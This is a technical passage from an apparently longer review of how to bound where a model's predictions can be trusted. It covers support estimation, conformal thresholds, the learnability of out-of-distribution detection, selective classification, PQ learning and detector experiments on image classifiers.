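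In lower dimensions the hull can give some information about errors. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets with between 2 and 3,758 variables. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls when it assigns wrong cases to a class or misses cases that belong there. Random forests averaged 0.88 inside the hull and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. The classifiers were still useful outside the hull, and their lower scores there may partly reflect the datasets, since some contribute many more inputs inside the hull than others.

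Barbiero and colleagues also expected performance to fall as the number of variables grew, but they found little relation between the two for random forests and logistic regression. Having many variables makes a region hard to estimate, but the variables can still make the answer easy to predict, for example when several of them carry the same information about it.

### Data that vary in few directions

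The exponents so far depend on the number of recorded variables, but data often vary in fewer directions. A photograph of a rigid object has as many variables as pixels. If only the camera's orientation changes between photographs, three numbers determine the whole image. The photographs then lie on a three-dimensional surface within the space of all images, so their intrinsic dimension is three.

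*Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) gives rates for both situations, measuring error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and the true support. If the support fills a region in all D variables and has enough probability around each of its points, the rate is (log n / n)^(1/D) for n inputs. Knowing that the support is convex does not improve this rate. If the support is a smooth surface of dimension d with no edge, such as a sphere, the rate is (log n / n)^(2/d). With 100 variables, and ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes about 10³⁰ times as many inputs if the support fills a region in all of them, and 32 times as many if it is a ten-dimensional surface.

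The conditions for the faster rate are restrictive. The inputs must lie exactly on the surface, but measurement noise in every variable spreads them over a region with all D dimensions. The surface must also have no edge, but training data often cover only part of a surface, and the boundary then has to mark where they stop. If someone photographs the object only from the front, the views from behind lie on the same surface but outside the support. A low intrinsic dimension does not help with the convex hull either. Balestriero and colleagues placed points on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and the sample size needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

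Finding the intrinsic dimension is much easier than finding the surface, at least in theory. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) shows that when n inputs lie exactly on a well-behaved surface among m recorded variables, the worst-case probability of choosing the wrong dimension is at most about n^(−n/(m−1)). For 1,000 inputs and 100 variables, this is around 10⁻³⁰, ignoring constants and a small correction to the exponent. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes the problem as becoming exponentially easier as the sample grows.

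Whether the dimension is low enough depends on the data. Barbiero and colleagues counted the uncorrelated directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in each of their 109 datasets. On average, the count was 63% of the number of variables. This method detects only flat surfaces, so it can overstate the dimension of data that lie on a curved one. But if data with 100 variables lay on a 63-dimensional surface, halving the error at the faster rate would take about three billion times as many inputs.

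### Guarantees about probability

A user can also control only how often the boundary rejects inputs, without trying to find the region's shape. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which derives guarantees from the ranks of held-out scores.

The user splits the available inputs in two. On one part they fit any score that is meant to be higher for more typical inputs, such as a density estimate. They then score the other part, say 999 held-out inputs, and set the threshold at the 50th lowest score. The boundary excludes any new input that scores below the threshold.

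If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The boundary refuses it only if its rank is among the lowest 50, so the probability of refusal is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties between scores can only reduce this probability. In general, a threshold at the kth lowest of m held-out scores gives a refusal probability of at most k/(m + 1). The calculation uses only ranks, so it holds for any number of variables and any density.

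The 5% refusal rate is an average over all the held-out sets the user might have drawn. If the scores have no ties, the rate for a single set has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so it usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. Choosing the threshold from held-out inputs is still better than choosing it from the inputs used to fit the score. If a one-class support vector machine had too narrow a kernel, for example, most held-out inputs would score very low, and the threshold would drop to accept 95% of them.

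However, the guarantee does not limit false acceptance outside the training distribution. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the score is −x, so that smaller inputs count as more typical. The boundary then refuses inputs above roughly 0.95, which satisfies the guarantee, but it accepts every negative number, including −1,000. A better score would refuse inputs like −1,000, but testing on held-out inputs cannot confirm this because they all lie in [0, 1].

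Like other errors measured under the training distribution, the refusal rate can grow when the deployment distribution differs from it. It can rise to 20% on average if the deployment density is up to four times the training density.

A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, applies to inputs that fall into distinct types. It estimates the probability that the next input will be of a type missing from the training data. The estimate is the number of types that occur exactly once in the data, divided by the total number of inputs. For example, suppose a company sorts 10,000 recorded car journeys by weather, road type and time of day, and 120 combinations occur only once. The estimated probability that the next journey has a combination missing from the records is 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

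This works because each journey can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 9,999. Its combination is missing from them in exactly 120 cases. On average, the share of such cases equals the probability that a new journey has a new combination after 9,999 earlier ones. The estimate is also stable in large samples, since replacing one journey changes the number of combinations that occur once by at most two.

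Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so every input would count as a new type. The same reasoning works if an input counts as new when no other input lies within a distance r. The share of training inputs with no such neighbour then estimates how often a new input would fall outside the union of balls of radius r and be refused. Among the six points of the previous section, only (3, 3) has no neighbour within a distance of 1, so the estimate for r = 1 is one in six. For r = 0.5, none of the six has a neighbour, so the estimate is 100%. An estimate from six points is very rough, but it suggests that balls of radius 0.5, which accepted A and C in the example, may be too small to cover most new inputs.

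The estimate shows how much probability lies outside the recorded types, but not where the missing inputs lie or whether the model would be right about them.

### Whether out-of-distribution inputs can be detected at all

Learning theorists study false acceptance more broadly by asking when a learner can detect inputs from outside the training distribution. The learner receives inputs from the training distribution only and produces a rule that accepts or refuses. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from some other distribution, and the rule should refuse exactly those. Detection is learnable if enough training inputs bring the rule's error close to that of the best available rule for every pair of distributions under consideration. This definition concerns where an input comes from, so a perfect detector could still refuse many inputs that the model gets right, as in the straight-line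 example.

No detector can reliably distinguish training inputs from others unless the distribution of the others is restricted. *GradPCA* (2025), which presents a detection method for neural networks, includes a proof that for any detector and any training distribution, there is another distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, the other distribution could contain only inputs that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts 95% of training inputs, and both kinds of input are equally common, it is right 47.5% of the time.

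Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine which restrictions would make learning possible. They first show that overlap between the two distributions can prevent it. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], all other inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and α is the share of inputs that come from the second distribution. For an input between 0.5 and 1, the best decision is to accept if α is below one half and to refuse if it is above. Since α cannot be determined from the training inputs, no learner can come close to the lowest possible error in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that, if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any family of rules that contains a real choice between accepting and refusing.

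Detection can be unlearnable even when the supports are separate. In ordinary classification with labels, learning is possible if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that this is not enough for detection with separate supports. Even with a finite VC dimension, detection is not learnable if every input is refused by at least one rule in the family and some rule accepts infinitely many inputs. For standard fully connected neural networks, they find that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR's size, so this positive result guarantees little at realistic sample sizes.

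Fang and colleagues get a more useful result when the number of possible training distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each training distribution, a single rule is close to the best against every other distribution that might accompany it. A developer who knows that unfamiliar images will differ clearly in content and style may be able to meet this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should design detection algorithms for particular settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

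Knowing the shape of the region can make the task much easier. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that knows a family of candidate regions and sees examples only from inside the true one. A natural strategy is to accept only inputs that lie in every candidate region containing the sample. This never accepts an input outside the true region, because the true region is one of those regions. The paper cites an earlier result that such learning is possible exactly when the family of all finite intersections of candidates has a finite VC dimension.

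If the candidates are boxes aligned with the variables, the strategy gives the bounding box, and the required sample grows only slightly faster than the number of variables, d. In the standard proof, a thin strip lies inside the true box along each of its 2d sides, and each strip contains a share ε/(2d) of the probability. If the sample has at least one input in every strip, the bounding box misses at most a share ε. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of inputs, n, is at least (2d/ε) × ln(2d/δ). With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 350 inputs for 2 variables, 2,400 for 10 and 33,000 for 100.

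If the candidates are half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary), their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. In two or more dimensions, these intersections have infinite VC dimension, so half-spaces cannot be learned from inside examples alone, although they are easy to learn with examples from both sides. Ben-David and colleagues add results for learners that must return one of the candidate regions and not an intersection of several. They prove that such learning requires a further condition besides a finite VC dimension of the original family, and that some families can be learned only by a learner that makes random choices.

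*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more favourable results by relaxing the definition of learning. Uniform learning requires one sample size that suffices for every pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the required sample size may depend on the distributions, and the learner determines when the sample is large enough. The table summarises the paper's results for two or more variables.

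| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are separate | impossible | impossible |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | possible | possible if the training support has a known maximum diameter |
| The supports are separate, and one of the densities changes gradually, within known limits | possible | possible if the training support has a known maximum diameter |
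| The supports are separate, and the training support is convex | impossible | impossible |
| The same, and the training distribution has a density | possible | impossible, even with a known maximum diameter |

Under the first row's assumption, training inputs that look uniform on [0, 1] may come from the whole interval or from very many separate points within it. In the second case, out-of-distribution inputs could lie in the gaps, and a learner that accepts the whole interval would accept them too. But a learner that accepts only the points it has seen would refuse almost every new input if the distribution really is uniform. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction α of inputs is out-of-distribution, no learner under this assumption can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of distributions. When α is 10%, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a rule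 that accepts everything.

Their proof also disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a family of finite VC dimension always contains a perfect rule. The counterexample is a family in which each rule accepts all of [0, 1] except one point. Its VC dimension is 1, but the learner cannot find the excluded point.

If the training and out-of-distribution supports are more than τ apart, a learner that accepts every input within τ of a training input, and no others, never accepts an out-of-distribution input. It can measure the share of fresh training inputs it still refuses, and collect more data until that share is small enough. If the out-of-distribution density changes gradually, few out-of-distribution inputs can lie close to the training support, so a smaller radius is enough. If instead the training density changes gradually, it has to fall to zero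 before the out-of-distribution support begins, which justifies accepting only inputs where the estimated training density is high enough.

The last two rows concern the convex hull of the sample. If the training support is convex, the hull lies inside it and never contains an out-of-distribution input. But the hull can also exclude most in-distribution inputs. If 99% of the training distribution lies exactly on the edge of a disc and the rest inside, a new point on the edge is almost never in the hull of earlier ones, so the hull excludes at least 99% of inputs, however large the sample. If the distribution has a density, the edge has zero probability, and the hull eventually covers almost all of the distribution as the sample grows. In high dimensions this can require a very large sample, because even a uniform distribution concentrates near the edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of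 the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

Non-uniform learning sets no limit on the sample size, and the required sample can grow exponentially with dimension even when the supports are far apart. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube whose side is ten times τ. A ball of radius τ around a training input fills less than 1/5^d of the cube, so accepting 95% of the inputs takes at least 0.95 × 5^d training inputs. That is 24 for two variables, about nine million for ten and more than 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. The user also has to know τ in advance and cannot estimate it from the training inputs, because they contain no examples from the other distribution.

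## Theory: what labels and assumptions add

The theorems of the previous section used only the training inputs and ignored their recorded answers, or labels. Labels show where a model is right, but only at the inputs that have them. For any set of labelled examples and any new input, there are two functions that fit every example but give the new input opposite labels. Any conclusion about the new input therefore requires an assumption about the true function that rules out one of them in advance.

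### Where all consistent models agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) makes one such assumption, that the true rule belongs to a known class of models and the labels contain no mistakes. The models in the class that agree with all the labelled training data form the version space, and the true rule must be one of them. If they all give an input the same label, that label must be correct. The paper's strategy accepts exactly these inputs and refuses the rest.

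Suppose each model in the class labels every number below some threshold negative and every other number positive. The training data have a negative label at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.6, so every consistent threshold lies between these points. The consistent models all label everything up to 0.2 negative and everything from 0.6 upwards positive, but they disagree between 0.2 and 0.6. If the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the certified region extends infinitely far beyond the support on both sides but leaves out 40% of the support.

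The region changes if the data stay the same but the model class is different. If each model is a single interval, positive inside and negative outside, the models that fit the data agree up to 0.2 and at 0.6. They can disagree above 0.6 because the data don't show where the interval ends. If the models are arbitrary unions of intervals, then for each unlabelled input, some model that fits the data labels it positive and another labels it negative, so the models all agree only at the two labelled points.

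No strategy that guarantees zero errors can accept more inputs than this one. Suppose a strategy accepted 0.5 in the threshold example and labelled it positive. A threshold at 0.55 fits the training data just as well but would make 0.5 negative. If that were the true rule, the strategy would be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove the general result in the same way.

They also show how to test an input without listing the whole version space. One adds the input to the training data with a positive label and checks whether any model in the class still fits, then does the same with a negative label. If some model fits in each case, the strategy refuses the input.

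Suppose that, in the earlier example with six training inputs, the five points of the L are labelled negative and (3, 3) positive, and the class is all straight-line boundaries. The strategy refuses input C, at (2.8, 2.8), because it could have either label, even though it is only 0.28 units from a training input. It also refuses B, in the empty space. It accepts A, just below the foot of the L, because A must be negative. The segment from A to (3, 3) crosses the foot, so no line can put both A and (3, 3) on one side and the whole foot on the other. The strategy also accepts (100, 100), which is 137 units from the nearest training input, because it must be positive. If it were negative, (3, 3) would be a positive point on the segment between two negative ones, which no straight-line boundary allows.

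The strategy is useful only if it accepts enough inputs, and with thresholds it does. A new input from the training distribution falls in the undecided gap only if it is closer to the true threshold than every labelled input on its side. Among 100 labelled inputs and one new one, at most two are the closest on their sides, so the probability of refusal is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

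1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m,

where N is the number of models and m the number of labelled inputs. With 100 models, 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 93%. For some classes, no bound can be better than this one by more than a constant factor.

Even simple infinite classes can be much worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and label them by a straight line between them. For each arc, all consistent lines agree on a polygon with its corners at training inputs, but the rest of the arc curves outside it. The strategy therefore refuses every new input with probability 1, however many labels it has.

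Less extreme distributions allow some guarantee. If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters and the possible classifiers are linear boundaries in d variables, the share of refused inputs is at most on the order of (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of training inputs. Ignoring constants, this is about 4% for two variables and a million training inputs. With ten variables, the bound exceeds 100% until m reaches about 10²⁸¹, so it is useless in practice, though the actual share refused may be far lower.

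A user can compute where the models agree but cannot confirm that the class contains the truth. Data can only refute this assumption, when no model in the class fits them. In the earlier straight-line example, the truth leaves the line y = x between 0.40 and 0.45 and again beyond 2. If the class is straight lines and the training sample misses the first stretch, the version space contains only y = x. There is then no disagreement, so the strategy accepts all inputs, including those in both stretches where the line is wrong. A richer class is more likely to contain the truth, but it leaves fewer inputs on which all the models agree.

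If the class does contain the true rule, the certificate holds for inputs from any distribution, because it applies to each input separately. A shift in the input distribution at deployment can change how many inputs the strategy refuses, but the accepted answers remain correct as long as the true rule stays the same. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends this kind of guarantee to inputs that an attacker has altered within a given distance.

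Mistakes in the labels can also leave the version space empty. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aim instead to match the best model in the class on every accepted input. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs refused shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The accepted answers can still be wrong wherever the best model is wrong. The strategy also requires finding the model with the fewest training errors, which can take too long, so Wiener and El-Yaniv use an approximation.

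### Errors that change gradually

Another possible assumption is that the model's error changes gradually from one input to the next. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use it for robots. Their model g predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the control signal, and f is the true next state. They assume that the error f − g has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that the errors at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For a new input x and a training input x′, it follows that

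|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − g(x′)| + L × |x − x′|.

Over a whole domain, the error is at most

ε = L × b + e,

where b is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest training input and e is the largest training error. Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a straight-line model on the interval from −1 to 2. There L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, so the error is at most 0.1859 anywhere in the interval.

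The trusted domain is a union of balls around training inputs, as in the estimator of Devroye and Wise, but here the radius depends on the model's error. A tolerance τ allows a radius of (τ − e)/L. With the figures above, a tolerance of 0.15 gives a radius of 0.18, but a tolerance of 0.1 allows no radius because the largest training error exceeds it. Knuth and colleagues also leave out training inputs where the model's error is far above average, so the domain can exclude a region where data are plentiful but the model is poor.

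To estimate L, Knuth and colleagues draw random pairs of inputs from the domain, observe the true system at each, and divide the difference in error by the distance between the inputs. They record the largest of these slopes and repeat the procedure with new pairs. According to extreme value theory, the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. If the recorded slopes follow the reverse Weibull type, which has an upper limit, L is finite and equals that limit. They fit this distribution to the recorded slopes, test how well it fits, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds L with a chosen probability, which was 97.5% in the experiments. Their planner uses three such constants, so its overall guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%.

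That probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs, and passing the test of fit does not prove that L is finite. In the example with the jump at 0.40, the line's error rises from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite L exists. Pairs on either side of the jump give larger slopes the closer together they are, and with enough of these pairs the test may detect the problem. But if no sampled input falls between 0.40 and 0.45, all the slopes are zero and nothing in the sample reveals the jump. The method also requires a deterministic system, because with randomness the same input could lead to two different outcomes, which would make the slope infinite.

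When the assumptions hold, the domain can be very useful. In a two-dimensional test, Knuth and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 points and used 1,000 more to estimate L, which gave an error bound of 0.215. Their planner kept the system far enough inside the domain that an error of this size could not carry it out. Over 70 runs, the system never strayed more than 0.199 from the planned path. With a planner that ignored the domain, it strayed by 8.7 on average.

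The amount of data needed to keep every point near a training input grows exponentially with the number of variables, d. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any one variable, the points within 0.05 of a single training input fill at most 1/10^d of the cube. Covering the cube therefore takes at least 10^d training inputs, which is 100 for two variables and ten billion for ten.

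A better model can reduce this number. If L halves while the training error stays the same, the permitted radius doubles and the minimum number of inputs falls by a factor of 2^d. Knuth and colleagues also tested a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six controls. They obtained an error bound of 0.134 from ten million samples, far fewer than the trillion that a spacing of 0.05 would require, because their estimate of L was only about 0.2, which allowed wide gaps in the data.

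*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) combines an assumption of gradual change with agreement between models. A fixed network turns each image into features, and the version space contains classifiers that take those features as input. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. Khosravani assumes that margins change by at most L per unit of distance and that the correct class at labelled image i has a margin of at least mᵢ. Every other class then has a margin of −mᵢ or less at that image, so none of them can have the highest score within a distance of mᵢ/L. If L is the same for all classes, the region where every classifier must agree is again a union of balls, one around each labelled image with its own radius.

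Khosravani tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using features from a network trained on the separate training images. With labels for 50 test images, the method certified up to 80% of the test set when Khosravani picked those images to cover as much of the feature space as possible, and up to 51% when he picked them at random. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, raising the labelled share from 0.5% to 5% reduced the certified share from 78% to 61% when he picked images for coverage. Additional labels change the trained classifier, which changes the margins and L.

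These constants describe the trained classifier and need not hold for the true labels. Khosravani therefore guarantees only agreement, and says that correctness requires further assumptions, such as well-separated classes in feature space. A user can calculate the balls but needs more labels to find out whether they contain images of another class.

### Adding unlabelled inputs from deployment

People who use a model usually have plenty of inputs from deployment, even if they lack the correct labels. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show that these inputs make a new kind of guarantee possible. In their PQ learning, P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier h and an accepted region S. With high probability, few inputs from Q must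 be both inside S and misclassified by h, and few inputs from P must fall outside S.

The error here is a share of all deployment inputs, unlike selective risk, which is a share of the accepted ones. If S accepts 10% of deployment inputs, an error of 2% means one in five accepted answers is wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues limit refusals under the training distribution P because no one can limit them in advance under the deployment distribution Q. If all the deployment inputs are of an entirely new kind, refusing them all may be the right decision. The share of inputs refused in deployment is at most the share refused under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

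Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h from the class on the labelled data. Start with S as the set of all inputs.
2. Among the models that agree with h on every training input, find the model c that disagrees with h on the most deployment inputs in S.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, remove from S every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.
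4. Otherwise stop, and return h and S.

In the threshold example, the labels leave everything between 0.2 and 0.6 undecided. Suppose h puts the threshold at 0.4, 30% of deployment inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, 1% lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and ε is 5%. A threshold at 0.6 fits the training data but disagrees with h on 30% of deployment inputs, so Rejectron rejects the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. On the inputs that remain, any threshold that fits the training data disagrees with h on at most 1% of deployment inputs. This is below ε, so the algorithm stops and accepts the inputs between 0.2 and 0.4, even though their labels are uncertain. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy would reject every input between 0.2 and 0.6.

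Step 2 can be done by minimizing errors on an artificial dataset, without checking every model in the class. The dataset contains each training input n + 1 times, with h's label, and each deployment input in S once, with the opposite of h's label. The model in the class with the fewest errors on this dataset is c. Repeating the training inputs n + 1 times ensures that c agrees with h on all of them.

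The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule agrees with h on every training input, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If S accepted inputs that h gets wrong, and these made up more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on them and the algorithm would have continued.

The limit on refusals depends on how complicated S can be. Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and S is the region where h and the models found in those rounds all agree. Because S contains every training input, a fresh input from the training distribution is likely to be in S, unless the class is so rich that S could include all n training inputs by chance and still miss much of the distribution. The class's VC dimension d limits this risk by limiting how many ways such regions can divide a sample.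 The algorithm does not estimate the support, which can have any shape and any number of holes.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 2ε and the refusal rate under P at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε requires about four times as many inputs, regardless of the number of variables. For estimating a support, the corresponding factor grows exponentially with the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can do better than order √(d/n).

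Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this limit by changing the goal. They charge 1 for each error and a fixed smaller amount α for each refusal, and choose the refusals that minimise the worst total over the version space. The expected cost per deployment input is at most

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

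For example, if α is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, the first term is 0.02. The second term falls much faster than Rejectron's bounds because Kalai and Kanade do not separately control refusals under the training distribution.

The table compares the guarantees for thresholds and for flat boundaries in 100 variables, with δ = 0.05 for Rejectron.

| Class | n | Rejectron, error at most | Rejectron, refusals at most | Kalai and Kanade, second term |
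|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (d = 1) | 10,000 | 18.7% | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| Thresholds (d = 1) | 1 million | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| Flat boundaries (d = 101) | 10,000 | no guarantee | 90% | 30% |
| Flat boundaries (d = 101) | 1 million | 21.7% | 10.8% | 0.4% |

These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be much lower.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that part of this guarantee needs no labels. A variant of Rejectron chooses the accepted region by searching for two models that agree on all training inputs and disagree on many deployment inputs. It has nearly the same guarantee but can refuse more. In the threshold example without labels, thresholds at 0.7 and 5 both classify the training inputs 0.2 and 0.6 as negative, but they disagree on every input between 0.7 and 5. If many deployment inputs lie there, the variant refuses them. Every model consistent with the labels is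 positive from 0.6 upwards, so Rejectron, which uses the labels, accepts these inputs.

A learner needs the unlabelled deployment inputs to determine which of its errors will be common. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one image that a classifier had got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies by slightly changing a single pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone which inputs to refuse, misclassified the copies. The researchers then trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, and refused the inputs that clearly came from deployment. With a suitable threshold, this simplified version of their method made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

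Users can measure the refusal rate on held-out training inputs. In Kalai and Kanade's method, they can also compute the worst possible loss on their deployment inputs, since it depends only on the class, the labelled data and those inputs. But they cannot confirm the guarantees' assumptions that the class contains the true rule and that this rule is the same in training and deployment. If a law changes which images are illegal, for example, the old labels are wrong for some new images, and users cannot detect this from the inputs alone.

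The guarantee is considerably weaker when no model in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best model has an error rate of up to η in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that its error and refusal rates are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

### Faster algorithms and what they assume

Rejectron needs a procedure that can take any dataset and find the model with the fewest errors on it. No fast procedure is known for many simple classes of models. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a standard Gaussian or the uniform distribution on strings of +1s and −1s. It places no such restriction on the deployment inputs.

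Their method relies on a pair of polynomials, one never above the true rule and one never below it. If the average squared gap between them is small, they nearly determine the true label for most inputs. For many classes, such polynomials exist when the training distribution is simple, but the gap could still be large on deployment inputs. The algorithm does not need to know the two polynomials. It searches for any polynomial, up to a given degree, whose average square is much larger in deployment than in training. It refuses the inputs where that polynomial is largest, then repeats the search. When no such polynomial remains, the average squared gap must also be small over the accepted inputs.

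For flat boundaries, Gaussian training inputs and perfect labels, the running time is about d^(log(1/ε)), where d is now the number of variables. Earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of d even in this case. With imperfect labels, the exponent grows to roughly 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Such an algorithm is efficient only in the sense that its running time is polynomial in d for each fixed ε.

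Goel and colleagues also improve algorithms for a related setting, in which the learner may refuse the entire deployment set if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms could refuse everything because of a shift much smaller than ε. The new ones tolerate a total variation distance of the order of ε, which makes them more useful in practice because training and deployment data rarely match exactly.

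*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only the average gap between the two polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. For some classes, the best known polynomials that meet this weaker condition have a much lower degree. One such class is DNF formulas, which are rules like "A and B, or C and not D". For formulas of size s on uniform inputs, the running time falls from about d^(√s) to d^(log² s).

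The weaker condition requires a filter that depends on the classifier's predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues first train a classifier on the labelled data. They then compare the averages of polynomials over training and deployment inputs, separately for inputs the classifier labels 1 and inputs it labels 0.

The filter allows the deployment averages to be up to about R times the training averages, because requiring equal averages would be too strict. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the classifier labels an input 1 if it is at least 0. Then it labels half of the training inputs and all of the deployment inputs as 1. Any region that keeps most training inputs must also keep most of [0, 1], so no acceptable region can make these shares equal. Each group of inputs the filter refuses has at least R times as much probability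 in deployment as in training. These groups have a total deployment probability of at most 1, so the filter refuses at most about 1/R of the training distribution.

This leads to a guarantee that shows the effect of imperfect labels. Take the model in the class with the lowest combined error in training and deployment, and call its two error rates λ₁ and λ₂. If the user allows a refusal rate of η on training inputs, the share of deployment inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most

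λ₂ + (λ₁ + lowest training error in the class)/η + ε.

When η is 5%, the bound multiplies the training errors by 20. If λ₁ and the lowest training error are both 0.1%, together they add 4 percentage points to the bound. If both are 1%, they add 40.

Both of these faster methods avoid a computational obstacle by making an assumption about the training inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether such assumptions are necessary. They require that low-degree polynomials of the training inputs rarely take values far above their average. Gaussian data satisfy this condition, but there is no general reason to expect that photographs or medical records do. For some classes, Goel and colleagues provide algorithms that check whether the training data have the properties their guarantee needs, and that still work if the data deviate slightly from the assumed distribution. λ₂ depends on the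 correct labels in deployment, so no test of the inputs can estimate it.

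## Experiments on classifiers: does unfamiliar mean wrong?

Researchers can count a boundary's mistakes directly using labelled images. They run a classifier on images from the training source and on images from elsewhere, then compare its answers with the labels. A detector's score may not show whether an image comes from the training distribution. Even a detector that always identified images from the training distribution correctly could accept wrong answers and reject right ones, as in the straight-line example.

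### What the detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the first problem. Most of the detectors it covers reuse the classifier. The classifier's last layer turns an image's features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Some detectors use the features. The best known computes the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the image's features to the nearest class centre, with more weight on directions in which the training features vary little. If e(x) stands for the features, μ for a class centre and Σ for the covariance of the features around their class centres, the squared distance is the smallest value, over all classes, of

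(e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ).

Other detectors use the logits. The simplest refuses an image when its highest softmax probability is low.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar images get familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

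Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlap almost entirely.

Li and colleagues tested how much of this failure lies in the features by training a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images. On the harder collections, the classifier still could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong, since a curved boundary might separate the features better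 than a linear one.

A second source of error is that only some feature directions help detection. When Li and colleagues chose the most useful number of directions for each unfamiliar collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. This choice required the unfamiliar images and did not carry over to other collections. For one network, the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on the other two.

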